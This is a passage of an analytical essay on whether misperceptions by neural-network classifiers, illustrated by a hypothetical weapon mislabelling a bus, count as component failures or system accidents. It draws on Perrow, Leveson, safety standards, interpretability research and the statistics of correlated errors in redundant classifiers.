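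Both judgments can be right, because one is about a single label and the other is about the classifier's whole record. Avižienis and colleagues say a system has a "dependability failure" only when its service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Each of the 100 wrong labels is a service failure, even if the buyer accepted that error rate. If the total rises to 2,000, the classifier also has a dependability failure.

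### Learned errors in safety standards

Engineers who design safety systems usually distinguish random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, from systematic failures, as does IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, repeats the standard's definition of a systematic failure. Such a failure is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can eliminate it.

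A misperception fits this definition well. The network gives the same picture the same label, and a fresh copy of the network will repeat the mistake. Training on different data may remove it, although *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) cautions that retraining an entire robot model may not fix the underlying fault.

ISO/IEC add to the many methods for preventing systematic failures in ordinary software to cover learned functions, which developers base less on a specification and more on data. They call a model "incorrect" if its training data does not cover important cases. This supports the component view, since by that standard a network can be defective even if its training ran as planned.

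Carmakers put such errors in a separate category called functional insufficiency, where nothing is broken but a function creates a hazard because it is not good enough for the situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers systematic and random hardware faults, while ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors such as cameras and radar.

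In May 2016, a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode did not brake for a truck crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, and the crash was fatal. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the federal investigators' finding that the car's system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". Such a system can have a fatal weakness even when none of its parts is broken.

The three categories can be applied to a classifier as follows:

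| Category | Example | Would an identical replacement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | A damaged memory chip changes some of the weights | Yes |
| Systematic failure | A programmer swaps the names of two classes | No |
| Functional insufficiency | The network relies on the background and mislabels a bus on bare earth | No |

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) builds on both car standards. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies, with a model of what causes them. Its scope also lists insufficient outputs separately from systematic and random hardware errors. In this scheme, a misperception by a healthy network is mainly an insufficiency, whereas TR 5469 treats learned functions mostly as an extension of the work on systematic failures. Insufficiencies and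 systematic failures are hard to separate, because a network's reliance on the background is also a deterministic flaw that only a change in development can remove.

These categories are meant to help engineers choose preventive measures, so they do not determine which of Perrow's classes an accident belongs to. They all place the problem in the AI component or its development, but an inadequate function, like a broken valve, can start either an anticipated sequence or a surprising interaction.

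The standards also depend on someone having set an acceptable error rate for the component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this step is complete, but that it is not complete for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. In aviation, according to Pai, engineers have traditionally assigned failure probabilities to hardware, but have relied on a rigorous development process for software. Pai expects regulators to require both a failure probability and a rigorous development process for learned components. This makes sense because a network repeats its mistakes, as software does, but has too many possible inputs for anyone to find and correct them all.

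No general standard yet sets requirements for learned safety functions. TR 5469 offers guidance and sorts AI technology into three classes. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), engineers can develop and review class I with existing techniques, class II only partly, and class III not at all. The same paper, from October 2026, describes TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as still under development. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026.

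### Accidents in which every component works

The engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) raised a more basic objection to looking for a failed component. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argued that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. It followed the rule, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. In her view, no component had failed, so more reliable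 components would not have helped.

Leveson calls this a system accident, but she uses the term more broadly than Perrow, whose definition requires several failures to interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that Perrow concentrated on failures although working components can also interact unsafely. Part of the disagreement is about the word "failure", since Perrow could reply that the computer's rule was a bad design or procedure, and therefore a failed component.

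The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is closer to the bus case. Its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed. Leveson classifies this as a system accident too, because the components met their specified requirements and the mistake was in the overall system design.

Whether the same reasoning applies to the bus depends on what counts as the classifier's specification. If the specification is to label every bus a bus, the classifier violated it. If it is to label no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles as hostile, the classifier may have met it. If it is to minimize the loss on the training pictures, the classifier met it well. For ordinary software, a written list of required behavior often settles whether the software worked as specified. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists the absence of such a specification among the problems of checking AI systems. Leveson's argument is therefore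 harder to apply to a learned component than to the reactor's computer, because people can disagree about whether the learned component worked as specified.

Her distinction between reliability and safety is easier to apply. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification under given conditions, and safety depends on the system around it. A classifier that mislabels 1 percent of buses might be equally reliable in a photo archive and in a weapon, but its errors could kill people only in the weapon.

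In recent work on AI safety, Dobbe builds on this distinction, arguing that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He recommends that designers expect AI models to fail and concentrate on whether the safeguards will work when that happens. This is compatible with calling the wrong label a component failure, since designers can only build a safeguard against wrong labels if somebody anticipated them, but it means that the wrong label is only part of the explanation. In Leveson's model, an investigator would start from the rule that the weapon must not fire at civilian vehicles and ask why only the classifier's label enforced it.

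Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that good benchmark results, including those on robustness tests, describe a component and do not by themselves show that a system is safe. They also object to treating a large model as a single component, because this folds "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion" into it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with a pressure gauge. The people who collected the pictures, chose the classes and decided when the network was good enough all influenced the label on the bus, and none of them appear in a diagram with one box marked "classifier". Analysts can also divide the inside of that box into parts in different ways.

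### Training data and design as components

One can answer the claim that nothing failed by pointing to DEPOSE, Perrow's list of components, which covers far more than equipment. The loss function and the choice of camera belong to design, the test routine belongs to procedures, and the training pictures can count as supplies and materials. If the network faithfully reflects a poor dataset, then the dataset is the failed component.

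Many engineers already think of data in this way. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) includes poor training data among the faults that can cause an AI system to fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, along with the causes and consequences. Its list includes missing data, wrong labels and shortcut learning. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on data, with separate steps for writing a dataset's requirements and checking that the dataset meets them.

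A poor objective can also be the failed component. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped decide which American patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients spent far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still misjudge who needs extra care, because the failure is in the designers' choice of what to predict.

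The reply works, but it could work for any accident. Leveson warned that investigators can always trace a chain of events further back, and that they choose where to stop. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo and the flight computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson lists seven explanations, including haste in the cockpit, inconsistent charts, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains how the pilot's intention led to the wrong entry. For the bus, an investigator could blame the dataset, the official who approved the test, or the commander who sent the weapon to a district with dirt roads. Perrow assumed that none of the six kinds of component is ever perfect, so an investigator who looks back far enough will always find one that failed.

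Perrow's theory has a similar circularity problem. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes his admission that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents. An investigator who infers from the weapon hitting a bus that the dataset was bad is reasoning the same way.

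Investigators can avoid this by judging each component against a requirement that existed before the accident. If the army asked for pictures of buses on every kind of ground and the supplier delivered only buses on asphalt, the dataset failed. It also failed if careless workers labeled some of the buses as launchers. If nobody wrote a requirement, investigators can use what competent developers were doing at the time as the standard.

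Some misperceptions will not pass this test. Suppose the dataset met every requirement, the weapon stayed in the area it was tested for, and the bus was one of the expected 1 percent. Then the misperception could have happened without any earlier component failing. In the shape-and-background example, even the best rule is wrong for 5 percent of the training pictures, because the two cues don't contain enough information. "Component failure" would no longer exclude anything if every imperfect function counted as a failed design, so relying on so few cues shouldn't count as one just because the rule makes some errors. In such a case it is better to say that the classifier itself failed, in Avižienis and colleagues' sense, at a rate its buyers had accepted.

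Even if the data did fail, the accident may not be a component failure accident, because system accidents also begin with failed components. It is a component failure accident only if the designers also anticipated the kind of links that followed. For an ordinary shortcut, they usually did. Developers have known for years that networks pick up on backgrounds and that a test set from the same collection will not reveal it. A competent developer can trace the path from one-sided pictures to a wrong label and a shot, much as a reactor engineer could trace the path from a blocked channel to melted fuel.

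Other links are less familiar. In Shaya's radar experiment, adding steep-angle images of some vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the other types at that angle. Nothing was wrong with the added images, and a developer could reasonably have expected them to help. If a weapon struck a bus for this reason, investigators could still call the dataset incomplete, but they would find it much harder to argue that the designers had anticipated how the gap would cause the error.

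## Can the error be an interaction among the network's own parts?

So far, the classifier has counted as one component with one output. But it contains millions of weights, and each label depends on many intermediate results. If those results count as parts, the classifier may have mislabeled the bus because several of them, each harmless on its own, combined badly. The error would then resemble a system accident on a very small scale.

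### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Writers who apply Perrow's theory to AI often start from the difficulty of understanding what a network does. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) write that deep networks have "unknown complexity" because people cannot directly interpret the outcome for inputs the network has not seen. Their example is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, such as finding each word's part of speech and then choosing a foreign word for it. Developers could check each step's result and catch errors before the next step. A modern network does the whole translation at once, so developers no longer have these intermediate results to check.

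Target recognition has the same problem. If a program first outlined the vehicle and then compared the outline with a catalog, someone could see that the outline included a patch of ground. A classifier that goes straight from pixels to a label produces no outline to check.

The loss of checkpoints is a good reason to expect surprises, and Perrow listed limited understanding among the sources of complexity. But people can fail to understand a system whose parts hardly interact, so unknown complexity is not the same as interactive complexity. Bianchi and colleagues put adversarial attacks and poor results on unfamiliar data in a separate category, incompleteness, which covers systems that work only up to a certain level of performance. Under their scheme, a bus mislabeled on unfamiliar ground is therefore mainly a case of incompleteness.

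They judged the AI of 2023 to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. That judgment is out of date, since developers now routinely connect models. Within a single network, the layers have always met some of Perrow's criteria for tight coupling, because they run in a fixed order and too fast for anyone to intervene between one layer and the next.

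*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes Maas's (2018) argument that even AI built for one narrow task is prone to normal accidents because it is complex and opaque, it interacts quickly, its designers have competing objectives, and developers race one another. Only complexity and opaqueness concern the inside of a network. The other reasons could also apply to a weapon with ordinary software.

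*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) classes an accident as a normal accident, rather than a component failure accident, when the operators cannot comprehend the events and interactions that lead to it. By this measure the bus looks like a normal accident, since nobody in the crew could explain the label.

Not knowing what is happening is different from not knowing why. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know that a valve was open and the core was losing water. A crew that looked at the camera picture would see at once that the vehicle was a bus and the label was wrong, even if they couldn't say why the classifier had produced that label. An operator who knows that a valve is stuck does not need to know whether rust or dirt caused it, and nobody would call the event a system accident just because the cause was unknown. If the crew sees only the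 label, they don't know what is happening either, but then the fault lies in the weapon's display.

Williams and Yampolskiy write that the difference between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", because a process that seems complex to a new operator can become linear with experience. So the same network could be complex to a crew and fairly linear to its developers.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) offers a classification that comes closer to the case of the bus. It divides AI failures into isolated failures and system failures. In an isolated failure, the harm is what one would expect from the underlying fault. In a system failure, the harm does not match the fault, or it comes from interactions between components rather than from the failure of any one of them. Its example of a system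 failure is the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief stock market collapse to which several trading algorithms contributed although each worked as intended.

Gipiškis and colleagues also mention a self-driving car that has an accident because it cannot recognize certain objects. They list it under "AI inadequacy", a category that answers a separate question about technical causes, so the accident still has to be classified as an isolated failure or a system failure. It is an isolated failure because a collision is the expected harm when a car doesn't recognize an object. The bus is an isolated failure for the same reason, unless the cues inside the classifier count as components, in which case the wrong label might come from an interaction between them.

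### Three cues that mislead together

Suppose the weapon also has a heat camera, and its classifier combines three cues:

score = 1.5 × shape + background + heat.

Each cue is +1 if it points to the true class and −1 if it points to the other. The label is correct when the score is above zero.

| Misleading cues | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Correct |
| Background only | 1.5 | Correct |
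| Heat only | 1.5 | Correct |
| Shape only | 0.5 | Correct |
| Background and heat | −0.5 | Wrong |
| Shape and background | −1.5 | Wrong |
| Shape and heat | −1.5 | Wrong |
| All three | −3.5 | Wrong |

With relative weights of 1.5 for shape and 1 each for background and heat, the network makes an error exactly when at least two cues are misleading. Ordinary training could produce these weights. If background and heat are each right 9 times in 10, the log-odds of each is ln 9 = 2.20. If shape is right 27 times in 28, its log-odds is ln 27 = 3.30, which is 1.5 times as large. These weights are therefore the best ones if the cues are independent.

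The chance that at least two cues mislead is then

(27/28 × 0.1 × 0.1) + 2 × (1/28 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (1/28 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percent. A classifier that used shape alone would be wrong 3.6 percent of the time. The two weaker cues cut the errors by more than half because they act as backups. As at Three Mile Island, the backups cover each problem alone but not the combination. In about 59 percent of the errors, shape is right and the other two cues outweigh it.

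The calculation assumes that the cues mislead independently. Suppose instead that driving on dirt roads makes a bus engine run as hot as a launcher's, so that background and heat always mislead together. Each cue is still right 9 times in 10, but the classifier is now wrong 1 time in 10, which is worse than using shape alone. The road has linked two cues that looked independent, which is the sort of connection Perrow had in mind when he called the environment a source of complex interactions even in the most linear systems.

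The error still probably doesn't meet Perrow's definition, which requires multiple failures. Both cues were accurate, since the ground was bare and the engine was hot. They resemble the instruments at Three Mile Island that Perrow called "correct, but misleading", though several pieces of equipment had also failed there. Nobody gave the background the job of identifying vehicles, and training gave it a weight that already allows for its being wrong one time in ten, so it is hard to count its pointing to the wrong class as a failure. Leveson's broader concept of a system accident doesn't require any failures, so it fits this case better than Perrow's.

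The definition also requires that nobody anticipated the interaction, but anyone with the formula can write out the table in advance. An engineer who tested the cues one at a time would find that misleading background and misleading heat each lower the score by 2, and could add these to predict a drop of 4 when both mislead. A real network has far more cues, and even 30 cues, each either right or wrong, have more than a billion combinations. Nobody can check them all, but the kind of link is still familiar, as it was with the blocked coolant channel at Fermi.

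Real networks can do more than add up cues, however. Each layer passes its sums through a nonlinear function, so one cue can change how much another counts. For example, a network might use heat only when the ground is bare. An engineer who tested hot buses on asphalt and cool buses on bare earth would see no errors, and would have no reason to expect trouble from a hot bus on bare earth. This is a much better candidate for an unanticipated interaction than the sum of three cues.

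Experiments also show that a cue's influence can depend on which other cues were available in training. *MiMu* (2025) tested image models that had learned to rely on the background, on a watermark, or on both. When the cues were misleading, models with only the background shortcut did worst. Models with both shortcuts fell between the two single-shortcut groups, because they relied less on the background. So an engineer can't assume that a cue's weight in one network will be the same in another.

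### Whether a network has parts

The formula has one term for each cue, but a trained network need not keep shape, background and heat in separate places. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a longer time is affected only by their overall state.

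Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperature differences between cubicles in the same room disappear quickly, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can ignore the other rooms. To predict it over a day, they need only the average temperature of each room.

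A nuclear plant is nearly decomposable in this sense. Its two water loops exchange heat but otherwise do different jobs, so Perrow could list the failures at Three Mile Island one by one. System accidents in his sense happen when a normally weak connection between subsystems becomes important.

Engineers divide a network into layers, and each layer into neurons, which are units that each produce one number. But training lowers the loss whether or not each neuron has a distinct function. Researchers often find that a feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One reason is superposition, which Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* as a network encoding more features than it has dimensions for, so that different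 concepts share the same neurons.

A small example shows how superposition can cause errors. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent five features. The neurons' outputs can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, and each feature gets its own direction, with 72 degrees between neighbors. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the arrow extends in that feature's direction, and treats the feature as present if the result is above 0.5.

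When only "bare earth" is present, its reading is 1. The reading for a neighboring feature, "launch tube", is cos 72° = 0.31, which is below the threshold and does no harm. The neighbor on the other side of "launch tube" is "hot engine". When bare earth and a hot engine appear together, the reading for "launch tube" rises to 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the readings for the two features that are present drop to 1 + cos 144° = 0.19 each. The next layer therefore detects a launch tube, but neither bare earth nor a hot engine.

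This arrangement works well if neighboring features rarely occur together in training. It resembles Perrow's tanker example, in which oil reached the engine room because an oil tank happened to adjoin the pump room. Bare earth and hot engines have no logical connection with launch tubes, but they interact because the network stores them close together. An investigator who tested either feature alone would find nothing wrong. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions or more, so any two features can usually be much farther apart than in this example, and more than two features would normally have to combine to cause such an error.

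### What researchers have isolated in vision models

The clearest evidence that a vision network can have separable parts comes from CLIP, a family of models that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP models also learned to read, which can mislead them. In what researchers call a typographic attack, a CLIP model labels a picture of a cat as a goose because the word "Goose" is written across it. An advertisement for rockets on the side of a bus might mislead a weapon's classifier in the same way if the classifier were built on CLIP.

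The part of these models that processes images splits each image into patches and collects information from them in a summary called the class token. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that control how much information flows from each patch. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect of written words to a set of attention heads and blocked those heads' influence on the class token, leaving all other computations unchanged.

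In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found text-reading heads without using labeled pictures. They broke each head's output into features and looked at which pictures activated each feature. In some heads, a typical feature responded to pictures that looked alike, such as mallards, while in the text-reading heads it responded to pictures that shared only similar writing. They then stopped the text-reading heads from taking information from the patches.

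Suppressing the heads raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6 to 82.4 percent on one set of attacked pictures, and from 55.1 to about 70 percent on two other sets. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5 to 80.5 percent. One model lost 2.9 points there, but the loss shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers suppressed a head only if its output was unusually strong.

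Reading and recognizing objects are therefore separate enough in CLIP for engineers to suppress one with little damage to the other. The separation is incomplete, because Liu and colleagues left heads with intermediate scores unassigned. Still, this is the best real example of a harmful interaction inside a network. The model can detect both the cat and the word "Goose" in the picture, but it gives the wrong label because the written word outweighs the animal. However, researchers described typographic attacks as early as 2021, so a developer who uses CLIP today could hardly call this interaction unanticipated.

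Other visual cues are harder to isolate. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models recognize icons for abstract concepts, such as a burning face for "angry". They used transcoders, which imitate part of a layer using many features, only some of which are active at a time. Each layer they studied works with 768 numbers, and its transcoder had 49,152 features. They traced circuits, networks of features that contribute to a label. In a typical circuit, features for colors and simple shapes led to features for objects, which led to the abstract label.

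The researchers tested the circuits by adding random noise to the features on the strongest paths. When these features accounted for half of the traced contributions, strong noise cut the probability of the correct label to about one-seventh. The same noise in randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect. But the circuits did not contain everything the model used. To restore most of the score for the correct label, the researchers had to keep the circuit plus 3 to 4 percent of the strongly active features outside it.

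The correlation between a concept's importance in a circuit and how often its name appeared alongside the label in the training captions averaged only 0.06 to 0.08. A developer who searched the captions for likely cues would have learned almost nothing about which ones the model used. This supports the claim that people often cannot anticipate what happens inside a network. However, captions omit much of what is in a picture, and simple icons may not be representative of photographs.

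If transcoder features were the true parts of a network, one should be able to rebuild the network from them. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried this with two CLIP models, using transcoders that carry features from earlier layers to later ones. They replaced the block in each layer that processes every token separately, but not the attention heads. With one of the models, the results were as follows:

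| Test set | Original accuracy | Replacement for the class token only | Replacement for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% |

On CIFAR-100, the transcoders accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the outputs they replaced. But accuracy fell by more than ten points when the researchers replaced the blocks for all tokens in all layers, because small errors accumulated from one layer to the next. Replacing only the last few layers did little harm, and the other model, which divides pictures into smaller patches, lost less accuracy. So a list of parts can be nearly right for each layer and still describe the whole network poorly.

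Their results also complicate the idea that the layers are tightly coupled. They measured how much each of the 12 layers contributed to the last layer's output. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four largest contributions left accuracy almost unchanged, so there was considerable slack. But removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent.

Researchers have to decide what to do with whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes it in the circuit diagram as a separate "error node". This shows the gap openly, but an investigator might find that much of what caused a misperception is in that node. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder can be easy to understand and predict the outputs well, yet use its own shortcuts instead of reproducing the original circuit.

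How clearly a network divides into parts may depend partly on how engineers train it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. On simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and disabling them severely impaired performance. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method could explain up to 20 to 30 percent of the influential nonzero weights in such models, compared with 0 to 3 percent in ordinary ones. These results do not show that a vision model built this way would be accurate enough for a weapon.

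### How the choice of parts changes the answer

Even a complete map of a network's features would not show whether its errors are interaction failures, because that depends on how an analyst divides the system into parts. Ladkin illustrated this with an example he credited to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport.

Suppose two identical boxes each have an input wire and an output wire, and each box's output is connected to the other's input. A box sends a zero if it receives a zero, and otherwise sends nothing. Either both boxes send zeros to each other, or neither sends anything. Both outcomes fit the description of the boxes, so the description doesn't determine which will happen.

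If the two inputs are instead connected to each other, and the two outputs to each other, neither box can receive anything, so the system stays silent. Because the system behaves differently with the same boxes, Ladkin concluded that the original system has a third component, the interface between them.

Suppose the pair should pass zeros but stays silent. An analyst who counts only the two boxes as components finds that both work as described and reports an interaction failure. An analyst who also counts the interface as a component reports that the interface failed. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on an aviation accident, applies the same idea to Perrow, saying that the interface between parts can itself be considered a part.

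Ladkin's aviation example was a hypothetical fault in the Airbus A320, which has two computers that control the elevators and ailerons. If each is waiting for a message from the other, both will wait forever, so the pair fails even though neither computer has failed. Ladkin doubted that any component is indivisible under every scheme. For example, a doctor would not treat a pilot as a single unit, because a heart attack can cause a failure of attention.

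The three-cue classifier also gives different answers depending on how one divides it:

| Parts the analyst counts | Diagnosis when background and heat mislead |
|---|---|
| The classifier | One component failed |
| The three cues | Two cues interacted, and neither would have caused the error alone |
| The three cues and the rule that adds them | The rule failed because it gave shape too little weight |

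Based on the last diagnosis, engineers could raise the weight of shape from 1.5 to 2.5. The score with misleading background and heat then becomes 0.5, and the label is correct. But the label now always follows shape, so the error rate under the original conditions rises from 1.6 to 3.6 percent. On dirt roads, where background and heat mislead together, it falls from 10 to 3.6 percent. The original weighting is therefore faulty on dirt roads but the best available under the original conditions, so an analyst who calls it a failed component has to say where the weapon was supposed to operate.

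Ladkin's argument still allows some divisions to be better than others. He compared choosing a scheme to choosing two whole numbers that add up to 30. There are many such pairs, but it is still a fact that each adds up to 30. He also thought that a classification of causes is useful when its classes need different remedies. This suggests replying to his argument by preferring a division into parts that people can specify, test and repair separately.

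In 1999, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that in two Boeing 737 crashes and one incident, the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the one commanded. The board thought that one valve in the rudder's control unit had jammed and caused another to move too far. One could call this an interaction between two valves. But engineers could test the control unit in a laboratory, redesign it and replace it throughout the fleet, so it made sense to treat it as one component that had failed.

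By the same standard, an ordinary classifier is one component, since buyers can specify, test and replace it. The background cue it relies on meets the standard much less well, because nobody specified it and the usual repair is to retrain the network on better pictures, which can change every weight. CLIP's text-reading heads come closest to being separate parts, since researchers have found them, measured their effect and suppressed them with little loss in performance.

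One objection is that the answer then depends on the tools available. An investigator who cannot find text-reading heads would treat CLIP as one component, while one who uses the methods of Liu and colleagues could divide the same network further. This is a weakness of the criterion, but Perrow's definition already depends on what people know, because it refers to what they anticipated. Different purposes may also call for different divisions. Kroll and colleagues draw on the concept of emergence, which includes the idea that a system may need different descriptions at different scales. A developer who wants to repair CLIP needs to know about its heads, while an army choosing between two classifiers may not. An investigator should choose the division beforehand, as with the boundaries of the system.

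A more serious objection is that the criterion seems to reverse Perrow's theory. Perrow associated entanglement with system accidents, but by this criterion a more entangled network has fewer separate parts, and so fewer interactions between parts for an investigator to find. A completely entangled network would be a single component and could never have a system accident inside it.

But the systems Perrow studied had parts that people had designed to do separate jobs. The tanker's builders intended the oil tank and engine room to be separate, and the crew relied on that separation until oil leaked from one to the other. Ordinary classifiers are not designed to keep background and shape separate, and their users do not rely on such a separation. When background and shape combine to produce a wrong label, no intended separation has failed, so the error is better described as the failure of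 one component whose inner workings are poorly understood. That description would change if engineers built a network with separate modules for vehicles and surroundings, and an unintended connection led to the wrong label.

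## Do networks trained on similar data make the same mistakes?

Engineers who can't make a component reliable enough often install a second one as a backup. An army could buy two classifiers from different suppliers and let the weapon fire only if both label a vehicle as a missile launcher. A bus would then be in danger only if both classifiers mistook it for a launcher.

The usual way to estimate the risk of two parts failing together is to multiply their individual probabilities of failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation safety, gives the example of two parts, each with a 0.0001 probability of failing in a given period. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. Regulators rely on such calculations because laboratory tests can't run long enough to demonstrate failure rates this low. But the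 calculation is only valid if no shared cause can make both parts fail.

### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, several components fail from one shared cause. Downer describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged all the engines, which restarted after the plane dropped out of the ash cloud. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down for the same reason within milliseconds.

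In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasted common-mode connections, one of his sources of complexity, with the "dedicated connections" of linear systems. If a part serves only one other part, its failure spreads along a single path that designers can see on a drawing. A shared cause links parts that look separate on the drawing, so it can defeat a backup. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-mode failures on complex designs. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

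Training data can be a shared cause of error. If the suppliers of a weapon's two classifiers both collected pictures in which launchers usually stand on bare earth, both networks may learn to treat bare earth as a sign of a launcher and mislabel the same bus. A diagram of the weapon would still show the classifiers as separate boxes with no wire between them.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies three situations in which models are likely to share errors: their developers used the same dataset, used datasets with overlapping features, or started from the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In the last case, two suppliers could train their classifiers on completely different pictures of vehicles, and the classifiers could still make the same mistakes.

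### How correlation weakens a backup

Suppose each classifier mislabels a share p = 1 percent of civilian vehicles as launchers. The correlation r between their errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the classifiers always err together. It equals the covariance of the errors divided by their variance:

r = (P(both err) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Solving for the joint error rate gives

P(both err) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

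A weapon with one classifier would fire at 100 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles. If both classifiers must agree, the results are as follows:

| Correlation r | Both err | Civilian vehicles hit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 1 | 1.00% | 100 |

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second classifier prevents 99 of the 100 wrong shots. With a correlation of 0.6, it prevents only 40, and the joint error rate is about sixty times what the designers would get by multiplying the two error rates. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint rate expected from independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that the correlation would have to be extremely low before carmakers could use redundancy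 to reduce the testing they need.

Requiring both classifiers to agree also makes the weapon miss more real launchers, because it misses one whenever either classifier does. If each classifier misses 1 percent of launchers, the pair misses 1.99 percent when their errors are independent and 1.40 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Correlation therefore reduces the number of extra misses, but it also reduces the protection the rule provides.

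A single shared shortcut can produce a correlation of 0.6 between two classifiers' errors. Suppose buses on bare earth make up 0.6 percent of civilian vehicles in the test area, and both classifiers mislabel them every time. Suppose each classifier also mislabels another 0.4 percent of vehicles, independently of the other. Each then has an error rate of 1 percent, and they err together on about 0.6 percent of vehicles.

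If the army moves the weapon to a district where 20 percent of civilian vehicles are buses on bare earth, each classifier mislabels about 2,032 vehicles in 10,000. Both mislabel the same 2,000 buses, so the agreement rule prevents only about 32 wrong shots. The correlation between their errors rises from 0.6 to 0.98, although neither network has changed. A correlation, like an error rate, is reliable only for the conditions in which it was measured.

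### Programs written independently

Engineers had doubts about independence long before they used neural networks. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer follows the majority. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later argued that accidents can happen without component failures.)

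In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and then the researchers ran all the programs on the same million cases.

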